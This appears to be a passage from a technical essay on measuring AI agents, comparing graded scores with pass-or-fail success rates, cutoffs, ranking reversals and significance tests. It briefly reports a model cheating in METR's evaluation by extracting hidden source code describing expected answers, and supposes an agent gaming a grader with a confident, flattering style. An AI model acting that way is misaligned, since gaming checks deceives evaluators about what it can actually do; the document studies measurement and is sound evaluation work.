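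Some of the scales were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but the choice between ordinary scales also affected scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average score was 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 on the scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. In tasks that call for judgment, such as assessing a piece of writing, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% in tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

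The endpoints seem to matter more than the width of the scale. In a further experiment, 14 to 16% of scores shifted by more than 10 points on scales with a round maximum, such as 6 to 7, compared with 81.5% on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, possibly because the grader tends to give round numbers. If it gives a perfect answer 7 instead of 7.2, the converted score is 80 instead of 100.

This is a good reason not to compare graded scores from different scales. It is a weaker argument for pass-or-fail scoring, because the thirteen scales Kim and colleagues used were all numerical ranges, with no simple pass-or-fail verdict among them. Applying a cutoff to the grader's number doesn't remove the problem either. With a cutoff of 90, the average Arena-Hard score would pass on the scale from 0 to 5 and fail on the scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Keeping one scale throughout and describing each grade in words would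 address the problem more directly.

### Work that nobody can use yet

If an agent finds the right order but doesn't issue the refund, the customer gains little. For tasks like this, the success rate measures what the user cares about, and a mean score can make an agent look far more useful than it is. The unusable slide deck from KNOWS is an example.

This argument assumes that a pass means the work is usable. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* tested that assumption on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR checked its work with tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent couldn't see. The agent passed all of these tests in 38% of its runs.

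METR then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, asking whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was usable as it stood, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed.

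Four runs is a small sample. If a third of all test-passing runs were usable, four chosen at random would still all be unusable about 20% of the time. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR's own staff reviewed the runs rather than the projects' maintainers.

The repair times are more informative than the pass labels. METR estimated that the four runs that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of human work to become usable. The average for all 15 runs was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task, so even the failed runs may have been useful to a developer. However, METR describes the estimates as very rough, and they don't show how long it takes to find out what is wrong.

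Two of METR's examples show that a run that passes and a run that fails can be about equally close to being finished. In one, the agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji and other complex characters. The function passed a thorough set of tests, but the code was wordy and lacked documentation and tests of its own. METR estimated that it would take 15 minutes to fix. In the other, the agent added support for a new kind of type definition in Python, but its code ignored custom settings that users might have registered and failed two of the ten tests as a result. METR estimated 20 minutes to fix it.

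METR (2026) followed this up with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether an AI or a human had written them. About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged into the projects, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR points out that the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have met the maintainers' standard.

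The adjustment was necessary because maintainers don't always accept good human work either. METR also gave them 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. But when they rated how close each change was to being mergeable, the human changes averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored 80% or more. So the maintainers mostly recognized that the changes were nearly or completely ready, but often rejected them over the last details. The binary verdict was supposed to represent real usefulness, but in this case it was sensitive to small differences in taste.

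METR also counted a change as a success if its progress rating was at least 80%. After the same kind of adjustment, the agents again scored about half as high as they did on the tests. Maintainers' fussiness about final touches therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between test results and usability.

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, but usability is still a hard standard for current models to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

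The value of partial work depends on who receives it. The success rate is the right headline figure when an agent works unattended, because nobody will finish a task it leaves incomplete, such as a refund. If a developer is going to check and complete the work anyway, the time left to finish it matters more, and a graded score can come closer to measuring that time. In either case, the checks have to cover what the user needs. A maintainer who needs good documentation, for example, can't judge it from a perfect score on tests that ignore it.

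### Comparing agents and measuring reliability

A success rate of 40% is easier to explain than a mean score of 0.4, which readers can't interpret without knowing how agents earn points. Binary outcomes also make reliability easy to calculate. A mean score of 0.8 could come from an agent that scores 0.8 on all ten runs and never finishes the task, or from one that finishes it eight times and scores zero twice. Evaluators also have to define success before they can calculate measures such as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task.

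Repeated binary outcomes can also show where an agent is unreliable. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. An overall success rate near 50% therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each task.

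This is a strong argument for having binary outcomes, but evaluators can calculate them from graded scores at any time, and they can't recover graded scores from binary outcomes. A single success rate can also hide difficult decisions about what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluators made the same decisions. The same is true of graded scores, which would also need a rule about cheating.

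There is also a kind of change that success rates can't detect at all. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a cutoff. Now suppose that every score moves away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance from it. With a score $s$, a cutoff $c$ and a positive factor $d$, the new score is

$$s' = c + d(s - c)$$

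Scores above the cutoff stay above it and scores below stay below, so no verdict changes. Cole calls this a stretch. (If $d$ is less than 1, the scores move towards the cutoff instead, again without crossing it.)

Suppose an agent's four runs score 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the cutoff is 0.80. Stretching the scores by multiplying their distances from the cutoff by $d = 1.5$ turns them into 0.95, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.05. The mean score drops from 0.625 to about 0.54, because the one success gets slightly better while the failures get worse. The success rate stays at 25%, so a developer who looked only at that would miss the change.

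A third grade requires a second cutoff, say at 0.55, to separate partial successes from clear failures. The stretch moves the third run from 0.60 to 0.50, so the run drops from the middle grade to the lowest. Some stretches would still go unnoticed in a sample this small, because a score may move a long way without crossing either cutoff. To get a general result, Cole assumes the scores follow a Gaussian distribution.

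Such a distribution has two unknowns, its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s_d$. The success rate depends only on $(\mu - c)/s_d$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the cutoff. A stretch multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $d$, so the success rate stays the same. With a second cutoff $c_2$, the share of runs in the lowest grade also gives $(\mu - c_2)/s_d$. Subtracting the first value from the second gives $(c - c_2)/s_d$. Since the cutoffs are known, this determines the standard deviation and then the mean, so only $d = 1$ fits both the success rate and the share of runs in the lowest grade.

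For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Runs above 0.80 succeed, and runs below 0.50 get the lowest grade, so about 31% succeed and 16% get the lowest grade. Multiplying each score's distance from the upper cutoff by 1.5 lowers the mean to 0.65 and raises the standard deviation to 0.30. The success rate stays at 31%, but the share of runs with the lowest grade rises to 31%.

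Cole proves this for any number of criteria at once. With binary verdicts, each criterion can have its own stretch without changing even the full record of which criteria pass together. Adding pass-or-fail criteria therefore doesn't help, since each one brings another stretch that can't be detected from the verdicts. Adding a third grade to a criterion removes its stretch.

Cole also tested this on a language-model judge that applied seven criteria to answers from two sets of mathematics and science problems, MATH and SciBench. Cole constructed a stretch for each of the 14 combinations of criterion and problem set. All 14 were undetectable from the binary verdicts but detectable from three grades. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect a stretch of 1.5 at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic, because the test uses the exact distributions before and after the change,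 which a real evaluator wouldn't have.

Cole recommends keeping at least three grades. This does not necessarily contradict Sharma and colleagues, because they compared language models with human graders and Cole did not check the judge against humans. Cole's proof also requires the cutoffs to stay fixed, so a third grade is useful only if it keeps roughly the same meaning throughout. If a grader's idea of "partially met" shifts between two evaluations, the share of middle grades can change when the work hasn't. In Cole's own data, the estimated cutoffs drifted by more than sampling noise would explain.

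However many grades a scale has, it misses changes within a grade. If every score from 0.80 upwards is a full pass, a drop from 0.99 to 0.81 doesn't change the grade. Without the Gaussian assumption, scores can also shift between two cutoffs while every grade stays the same. Finer grades reduce this problem, and a continuous score removes it.

Even a continuous score can't distinguish real improvement from a change that only looks like improvement to the grader. Suppose better answers tend to score higher on every criterion, with larger gains on criteria that are more sensitive to overall quality. If an agent learns a confident, flattering style that raises scores in the same proportions as real improvement would, the grader's results will match those of an agent that has improved. Cole constructed a pair of such cases from the MATH data. They had the same distribution over all 2,187 possible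 combinations of grades, but their predicted shares of correct answers differed by about 18 percentage points. Cole's searches found no exact case in ordinary training, so such cases may be rare. Detecting one would take evidence from outside the grader, such as an answer key or an independent judge.

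## How success rates and rankings change with the measure

To calculate a success rate, evaluators have to decide how good a run must be to count as a success. That decision can change an agent's success rate by tens of percentage points and sometimes changes which of two agents ranks higher.

### Where cutoffs come from

METR bases its success cutoffs on human performance. Kwa and colleagues use 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, drawn from a larger collection called HCAST. An agent succeeds at one of these tasks if it achieves the score that the human participants were aiming for. On RE-Bench, the cutoff is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

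The average human score is a demanding cutoff, because about half of human runs fall below it if scores are spread evenly around it. Across HCAST and RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues counted 286 of 558 human attempts as successful. The cutoff also depends on which people take part. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, so a cutoff based on eight hours of contractors' work would presumably be lower than one based on eight hours of maintainers' work.

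Other benchmarks count a task as a success only if the agent fully completes it. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the grader checks the final state against 27 checkpoints on average. The main measure is strict binary completion. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, though its average partial score was 54.8%.

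The rule for passing can also have several parts. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the code that researchers released with a paper, delete the paper's main contribution, and ask an agent to write a better version. A run passes only if its final version beats the original on every metric and every test workload, including some that the agent never sees. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 58% of its runs. On 16 of the 48 tasks, none of the 12 agents had a passing run.

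Each run also gets an overall score from 0 to 100, but no cutoff on that score would reproduce the pass labels. Most runs that score higher than the original code still fail on at least one metric or workload, and some passing runs score no higher than the original. In one task, the agent has to speed up video generation while keeping three measures of image quality very close to the original's. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, closer to the output of the full, slow computation. It still failed because two clips did not meet the image-quality requirement.

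A pass also doesn't show how large an improvement is. In another task, the agent has to shrink private database lookups. Muse Wonder 1.0 found a method that shrinks each lookup far more than any other passing run did, but it got the same pass. The overall score doesn't reflect the difference either, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues noticed the method only when they read the code.

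Even a single paper can use "success" in two ways. In their maze study, Davidson and colleagues count only routes that reach the goal when they calculate the success rate. But when they analyse how many messages agents send, they label any run with a weighted outcome from 0.75 to 1 a success, which includes a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route.

### Raising the cutoff

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) show in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* how much a cutoff can matter. They collected more than 60,000 ratings of the answers that 41 language models gave to text-based work tasks. Raters who had done such work on the job scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or above means that the answer needs no edits.

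| Cutoff | What an answer must be | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Good enough to use as it is | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

All three success rates come from the same ratings. By subtraction, 10.3% of the answers scored exactly 7 and 22.7% scored exactly 8, so raising the cutoff from 8 to 9 lowers the success rate more than twice as much as raising it from 7 to 8. In general, moving a cutoff changes the success rate most when many runs score close to it.

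Mertens and colleagues use 7 as their main cutoff because they want to know whether AI can do the work without human edits. This is reasonable, but a reader who hears that AI succeeds at 60% of these tasks may imagine better work. The 27% figure is more relevant to an employer who would replace workers only with something better than average.

Some of Mertens and colleagues' findings depend much less on the cutoff. Success declines slowly as tasks get longer, whichever cutoff they use. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from 60% with a cutoff of 7, and by about 4 points from 27% with a cutoff of 9. The cutoff also matters less as success rates approach 100%. If recent trends continue, which they treat as a fast scenario, the best models will reach success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030 with a cutoff of 7, and 78 to 91% with a cutoff of 9,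 depending on task length.

A different cutoff can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A scores 7 on every run, while agent B scores 9 on half of its runs and 5 on the other half. Both have a mean score of 7. If success requires a score of at least 7, A succeeds on every run and B on half. If it requires at least 8, A never succeeds and B still succeeds on half. Which agent to prefer depends on how much worse a 5 is than a 7, and how much better a 9 is.

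### Requiring every step

When success requires every step of a task to go right, small differences in per-step accuracy between good agents become large differences in success rate. If an agent gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. The table gives the results for eight steps, about the length of a route in the maze study. The middle column is the average share of the route that an agent covers if its first mistake ends the run.

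| Chance of getting each step right | Average share of the route | Chance of getting all eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Raising each step's probability of success from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the task success rate by 49 percentage points and the share of the route completed by 32 points. A graded score can therefore also magnify the improvement if it depends on getting the steps right in order. A graded score that counts correct steps in any order would rise by only 9 points.

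Among weak agents, the success rate shrinks differences instead. Raising each step's success probability $p$ from 0.50 to 0.70 is a much bigger change, but it raises the success rate by only about 5 points. With eight steps, the success rate magnifies small differences when $p$ is above about 0.74 and shrinks them when $p$ is below that.

Longer tasks are harder to complete because the agent must get every step right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 66% of eight-step tasks but only 25% of 27-step tasks, though it gets the same share of steps right in both. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, completion likewise falls towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stay high.

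Real mistakes are not independent, however, so multiplying the probabilities gives success rates that are too low. The research benchmark in *Act As a Real Researcher* has 82 tasks with about six checks each. The best agent passed 89.7% of the checks. If its failures were independent, it would complete about 52% of the tasks, but it completed 68.3%. An agent running the small model Qwen3-Next passed 75.8% of the checks, which would imply a success rate of about 19%, but it completed 39.9% of the tasks.

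The main reason is probably that failures cluster. An agent may pass every check on an easy task and fail several on a hard one, and a single mistake can make it fail several checks at once. Mang and colleagues partly account for this when they estimate how hard their tasks are. If every run either beats two metrics or misses both, they merge the two, because counting them separately would make the task seem harder than it is.

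Even so, requiring every check to pass widens the gap between these two agents from 14 points on checks passed to 28 points on tasks completed.

The same arithmetic is behind an older dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2022, several researchers argued that some abilities appear abruptly and are hard to predict from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a "mirage". Mertens and colleagues summarize the reply as saying that the jumps may partly come from metrics that apply a threshold or are otherwise nonlinear.

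Suppose successive models get each step of an eight-step task right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. Their success rates on the whole task are 0.4%, 2%, 6%, 17%, 43% and 100%. On a chart of these success rates, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per step rises by 10 percentage points from each model to the next.

This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that every reported jump has this cause. Such a jump is still real and important to someone who needs the whole task done, because they gain far more from the last two models than from the first four. The argument is better as a warning about prediction, since someone who follows only the success rate may miss years of steady progress before the jump.

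The later work by Mertens and colleagues used pass-or-fail outcomes throughout and still found gradual progress, which also shows that a cutoff need not produce a jump. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%. With all three cutoffs, newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks as on long ones.

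This is good evidence about broad averages but weaker evidence about individual tasks, because the average over thousands of tasks will rise smoothly even if models master different tasks suddenly at different times. The kind of task seems to matter too. Kwa and colleagues found that success fell much more steeply with task length on software and research tasks, and Mertens and colleagues point out that a steep decline means abrupt gains on tasks just beyond what a model can do.

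### Models that change places

In the maze study, the two measures often agree about which models are good. For pairs of identical models, Davidson and colleagues report these results, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Mean weighted outcome | Success rate | Average score of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.38 |
| claude-haiku-3.5 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.40 |
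| grok-3 | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.32 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 0.38 |
| claude-opus-4.1 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.46 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.58 |
| o3 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.65 |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other two. A successful run scores 1, so the mean score $M$ depends on the success rate $R$ and the average score of the failed runs, $f$:

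$$M = R + (1-R)f, \qquad f = \frac{M-R}{1-R}$$

Claude-haiku-3.5 and grok-3 have the same mean weighted outcome, but grok-3 finishes about one maze in eight and claude-haiku-3.5 finishes almost none. Here the success rate separates the two models, although graded scores can distinguish between models that rarely finish.

The last four models in the table are in reverse order on the two measures. O3 has the highest mean score of the four and the lowest success rate, while gemini-2.5-pro has the lowest mean score and the highest success rate. The difference comes from the failed runs, in which o3 gets about 65% of the way on average, compared with 38% for gemini-2.5-pro. The Gemini figure is rough because only about a quarter of its runs failed.

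This reversal could be due to chance, because the intervals for o3 and gemini-2.5-pro overlap on both measures. Neither measure clearly shows which of the two is better at these mazes.

Davidson and colleagues tabulate both measures for 18 models, each paired with itself, which gives 153 comparisons between two models. The two measures rank the models differently in 13 of these. Six are between models in the bottom four of the table, and the other seven are between five models with success rates of 5% or less. Gpt-5, grok-4 and grok-3-mini are the top three on both measures.

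The choice of measure can matter more for narrower questions. Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and found that results often depend on which one starts the conversation. When gpt-5-mini is paired with gpt-4.1, the mean weighted outcome is 0.71 ± 0.05 if gpt-5-mini starts and 0.76 ± 0.05 if gpt-4.1 starts, so the order seems to make little difference. But the success rate is 0.36 ± 0.08 if gpt-5-mini starts and 0.54 ± 0.08 if gpt-4.1 starts, so on this measure it is clearly better for gpt-4.1, the weaker model, to go first.

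*Act As a Real Researcher* has similar reversals. It tests 20 combinations of a model and a scaffold, with one run per task. For every combination, the share of checks passed is much higher than the share of tasks completed. The text gives the gap as 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points, though the paper's table has gaps as small as 19.1. In the Hermes Agent scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes more checks than Qwen 3.6 Plus (83.4% against 80.5%) but completes fewer tasks (54.4% against 61.4%). The difference in completed tasks is about six out of 82, so it is weak evidence that Qwen is better at completing tasks.

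The paper explains the larger gaps of weaker agents by saying that they more often solve part of a task. This is true, but it can give the wrong impression of their failed runs. From the formula above, the gap between the two measures is

$$M - R = (1-R)f$$

An agent can therefore have a large gap between its graded and binary scores because it fails often, even if its failed runs are no better than another agent's. In this benchmark, agents with larger gaps usually pass a smaller share of checks in their failed runs. Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs pass about 65% of their checks in all three scaffolds, while Kimi K2.6's pass only about 52%. Claude Opus 4.7 still has a fairly small gap because it fails less often.

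### What a mean score says about the success rate

A mean score leaves a wide range of possible success rates. Rearranging the same formula gives

$$R = \frac{M-f}{1-f}$$

For a given mean score, the success rate is highest when the failed runs score 0, because the successes must then supply all the points. In that case $R = M$. It is lowest when the failed runs score as much as a failed run can. If that maximum is $s$, then

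$$\max\left(0, \frac{M-s}{1-s}\right) \le R \le M$$

The refund task has five equally weighted checks, so a failed run can score at most 0.8. A mean score of 0.9 is consistent with any success rate from 50% to 90%. An agent with a mean of 0.8 or less may never have succeeded.

The range widens as the scoring gets finer, because a failed run can score closer to 1. With $n$ equal checks, $s$ is $(n-1)/n$ and the lower limit is $1 - n(1-M)$, or 0 if that is negative. An agent that passes 95% of checks on tasks with eight checks each must have completed at least 60% of the tasks, but with 27 checks each it may have completed none.

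If an agent's mistakes are independent, its success rate is near the lower limit. With eight checks and a 95% chance of passing each, the success rate is 66%, and the lower limit is 60%. The rate is this low because independent mistakes tend to fall in different runs, and one mistake is enough to make a run fail. If the same number of mistakes fell in just a few runs, many more runs would succeed.

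Two tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* have the same mean score but very different success rates. On each, the 20 agents passed 45% of the checks on average. One task asks agents to detect inflated baselines, and 45% of the agents completed it, so the rest passed none of the checks. On the other, a test of data awareness, only 5% succeeded, and the failed runs passed about 42% of the checks on average.

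The maze study's mean scores are also compatible with a wide range of success rates. If every route had eight steps, a failed pair could score up to 0.875 by stopping one step short. O3's mean of 0.88 would then be possible with a success rate as low as 4%, but its actual rate was 66%.

The upper limit assumes that failed runs score at least 0. In the maze study, a pair that moves away from the goal can score less, so the success rate can exceed the limit. For example, if half the pairs reach the goal and the other half score −0.25, the mean is 0.375 and the success rate is 0.5. The limit also changes if runs can succeed with less than a perfect score. With a cutoff of $c$, the success rate can be as high as $M/c$ (or 1, if that is smaller), because successful runs may score as little as $c$.

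A bonus for finishing the whole task makes the mean score more informative about the success rate. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests robots that move four objects between a basket and a counter. Each object earns 1 point if it ends up in the right place, or 0.8 if the robot lifts it but fails to place it properly. The robot gets another point if all four objects are in place, and the total is divided by five. A run that places three objects and drops the fourth scores (3 + 0.8)/5 = 0.76, the highest score a failed run can get. Without the bonus, it would score 3.8/4 = 0.95. A mean score of 0.88 therefore implies a success rate of at least 50% with the bonus, but without it the same mean could occur even if every run failed.

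Zhao and colleagues report that their training method raised the robots' average "success score" by 10.3 points with one way of choosing between actions. They explain in an appendix that this is the mean score, not the share of runs that moved all the objects. Readers could easily mistake it for a success rate, because the paper's simulation results are success rates. A 10-point rise in the mean could come entirely from robots that still fail but drop fewer objects.

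A ranking is even less informative about how often an agent succeeds. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies ways for an agent to recover after a failed step, such as trying again or handing over to another agent. Suppose one option works 90% of the time and another 80%. If each is tried once, the probability that only the first works is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that only the second works is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. These probabilities are the same if the options work 20% and 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.1). A record of which option did better therefore can't distinguish two good options from two bad ones, however many trials it covers.

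Rankings can be consistent because every option fails. Xu and colleagues tried three recovery options with the model GPT-5.6 Luna on 12 failed tasks. When they gave each option a single trial and repeated the comparison, the result was the same best option, or the same tie, 85.4% of the time. But in every case where the results matched, all three options had failed both times. On new runs, the winning options succeeded only 1.4% of the time.

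## Why the two measures can disagree about significance

A comparison of two agents can show a statistically significant difference in mean scores but not in success rates, or the reverse. Sometimes the cause is low statistical power, because a test on binary outcomes may need more runs to detect the same improvement. In other cases the agents differ on one measure and hardly at all on the other, so more runs may never make the two tests give the same result.

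### Successes and failures in a difference of means

As before, an agent's mean score is $M = R + (1-R)f$, with $R$ for its success rate and $f$ for the average score of its failed runs. Take two agents, A and B, and let $\Delta$ stand for B's value minus A's and a bar for the average of the two. Multiplying out the formula gives $M = R + f - Rf$. The difference in the product $Rf$ is $\bar f\,\Delta R + \bar R\,\Delta f$, so

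$$\Delta M = \Delta R\,(1-\bar f) + (1-\bar R)\,\Delta f$$

The $\Delta R$ term is the contribution of extra successes. Each one adds $1-\bar f$, because the run would otherwise have scored about $\bar f$. The $\Delta f$ term is the contribution of failed runs that get further, and its weight grows as more runs fail. A test on binary outcomes uses only the success rates, so changes in $f$ don't affect it.

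Two invented examples, with 100 runs per agent, show how far apart the tests can be:

| Example | Agent | Successes | Average score of failures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | B | 12 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 2 | A | 30 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

A simple test statistic is $z$, the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below $-1.96$.

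In example 1, B's mean score is 0.192 higher. The two extra successes contribute only 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 of that, and the better failures contribute 0.89 × 0.2 = 0.178. If each agent's failures all get exactly the average score, the standard error is about 0.031 and $z$ is about 6.2. For the success rates, the standard error is about 0.044 and $z$ is only 0.45, a p-value of 0.65. (Real failures vary, which lowers the graded $z$. With a standard deviation of 0.2 among the failures it would be about 4.7, still far past the threshold.)

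B gets much further when it fails but hardly succeeds more often, so it would be wrong to say that the binary test missed its improvement. If the true success rates are 10% and 12%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 3,800 runs per agent, and the gain would still be two percentage points.

In example 2, A succeeds three times as often as B. The binary difference is significant, with a $z$ of about 3.5 in A's favour and a p-value of about 0.0004. B's mean score is 0.02 higher than A's, but that difference is far from significant ($z$ is about 0.49). Relative to A, B's fewer successes lower its mean by 0.14 and its higher-scoring failures raise it by 0.16, so these effects almost cancel. If B's failures scored 0.6 on average, its mean would be 0.64 and its lead would be highly significant too. The binary measure would then significantly favour A while the graded measure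 significantly favoured B, and both results would be correct.

The maze study shows a milder form of this cancellation. Letting gpt-4.1 start instead of gpt-5-mini raises that pair's success rate by 18 percentage points but its mean weighted outcome by only 0.05. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the reported intervals imply p-values of about 0.002 for the success rate and 0.17 for the mean weighted outcome. The failed runs cover about 48% of the route when gpt-4.1 starts and 55% when gpt-5-mini starts. In the formula, the extra successes add about 0.09 to the mean weighted outcome, and the lower coverage in failed runs subtracts about 0.04.

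However, the average score of failures can fall even if no run got worse. If pairs that used to stop just short of the goal now reach it, they no longer count as failures, and the average covers only the runs that went badly all along. The formula splits the difference in means correctly, but the two parts may have the same cause.

### Four tests

The right test depends on whether the scores are binary or graded and on whether the agents attempted the same tasks.

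Fisher's exact test compares two success rates from separate sets of runs. Suppose one agent succeeds in all 20 of its runs and another in 16 of 20. Four of the 40 runs failed. If the agents were equally good, any four of the 40 would be equally likely to be the failures, so the chance that all four belong to the second agent is

$$\frac{20}{40}\times\frac{19}{39}\times\frac{18}{38}\times\frac{17}{37} \approx 0.053$$

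The opposite result, with all four failures on the first agent's side, would be just as extreme, so the p-value is 0.11.

McNemar's test is for binary outcomes on the same tasks. It ignores the tasks on which both agents succeed or both fail, and checks whether one agent succeeds on more of the remaining tasks than chance would explain. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use it to test whether a language model has become less accurate after changes that make it cheaper to run. In one comparison, they stored part of Llama-3.1 8B's working memory at lower precision and gave both versions 25,282 benchmark questions. The lower-precision version got 1,241 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong.

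That is a drop in accuracy of only 0.79 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.000017. A test that treated the two sets of answers as independent would give about 0.04, because it would count the varying difficulty of the questions as noise. (These p-values are one-sided: they count only results at least as bad for the cheaper version. When the difference lies in the expected direction, that halves the usual two-sided p-value.)

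McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the two agents' outcomes differ. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions, and got the same outcome every time on 5,604 of them. They recommend removing such questions when the only aim is to detect a decline. With graded scores, following this advice would discard useful information, because two agents that always fail a task may still differ in how much of it they complete.

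The t test compares mean scores. It divides the difference between them by a standard error estimated from the scores, and allows for the uncertainty in that estimate when there are few runs. If the agents attempted the same tasks, the test uses the difference on each task. It works well when the means would be roughly normally distributed across repetitions of the experiment. This is usually true with many runs, but can be false when there are few runs and some of the scores are extreme.

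A permutation test avoids that assumption. If the agents are equally good in every respect, it shouldn't matter which agent's name is on which score, so the evaluator randomly shuffles the names many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in $b$ of $m$ shuffles, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. When both agents attempted the same tasks, each shuffle randomly swaps or keeps the two scores on each task.

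The same procedure works on binary outcomes. When Kübler and colleagues tried it on simulated pass-or-fail data, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.219 and the exact McNemar test 0.220. An evaluator can therefore switch from graded scores to binary outcomes while keeping the same test, and see what the cutoff alone does to the p-value. (All four tests in their basic form need independent runs or tasks, so repeated runs of one task need extra care.)

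### The power that a cutoff costs

Suppose the scores of two agents follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and one mean is higher by a small amount $\delta$, measured in standard deviations. If the cutoff is $c$ standard deviations from the mean, moving the whole distribution up by $\delta$ raises the success rate by about $\varphi(c)\,\delta$, where $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. In these units a graded score has variance 1, while a binary outcome has variance $\Phi(c)(1-\Phi(c))$, where $\Phi(c)$ is the share of runs below the cutoff.

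The number of runs that a test needs is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. The efficiency of the binary test relative to the graded one is therefore

$$E = \frac{\varphi(c)^2}{\Phi(c)\,(1-\Phi(c))}$$

An efficiency of 0.5 means that the binary test needs twice as many runs for the same power.

| Success rate | Efficiency | Binary outcomes needed to match 100 graded scores |
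|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 174 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 292 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 447 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 1,394 |

Binary scoring loses the least information when half the runs succeed, but even then the loss is equivalent to discarding 36 of every 100 runs. The loss depends only on how far the success rate is from 50%, so it is the same at 90% as at 10%. It is greatest near 0% or 100%, where nearly all runs fall on one side of the cutoff and the binary scores distinguish very few of them from the rest.

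Statisticians have warned for decades that splitting a graded variable in two lowers statistical power. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, derived the same expression for the correlation between two variables when one of them is split. His result is relevant here because comparing two agents amounts to correlating the score with the identity of the agent. In his main example, a study has 80 cases and the true correlation is 0.30. With the full scores, the power is 0.78. Splitting one variable at its mean lowers the power to 0.57, which the full scores would reach with only 50 cases. Splitting it one standard deviation from the mean lowers the power to 0.43, which the full scores would reach with 35 cases.

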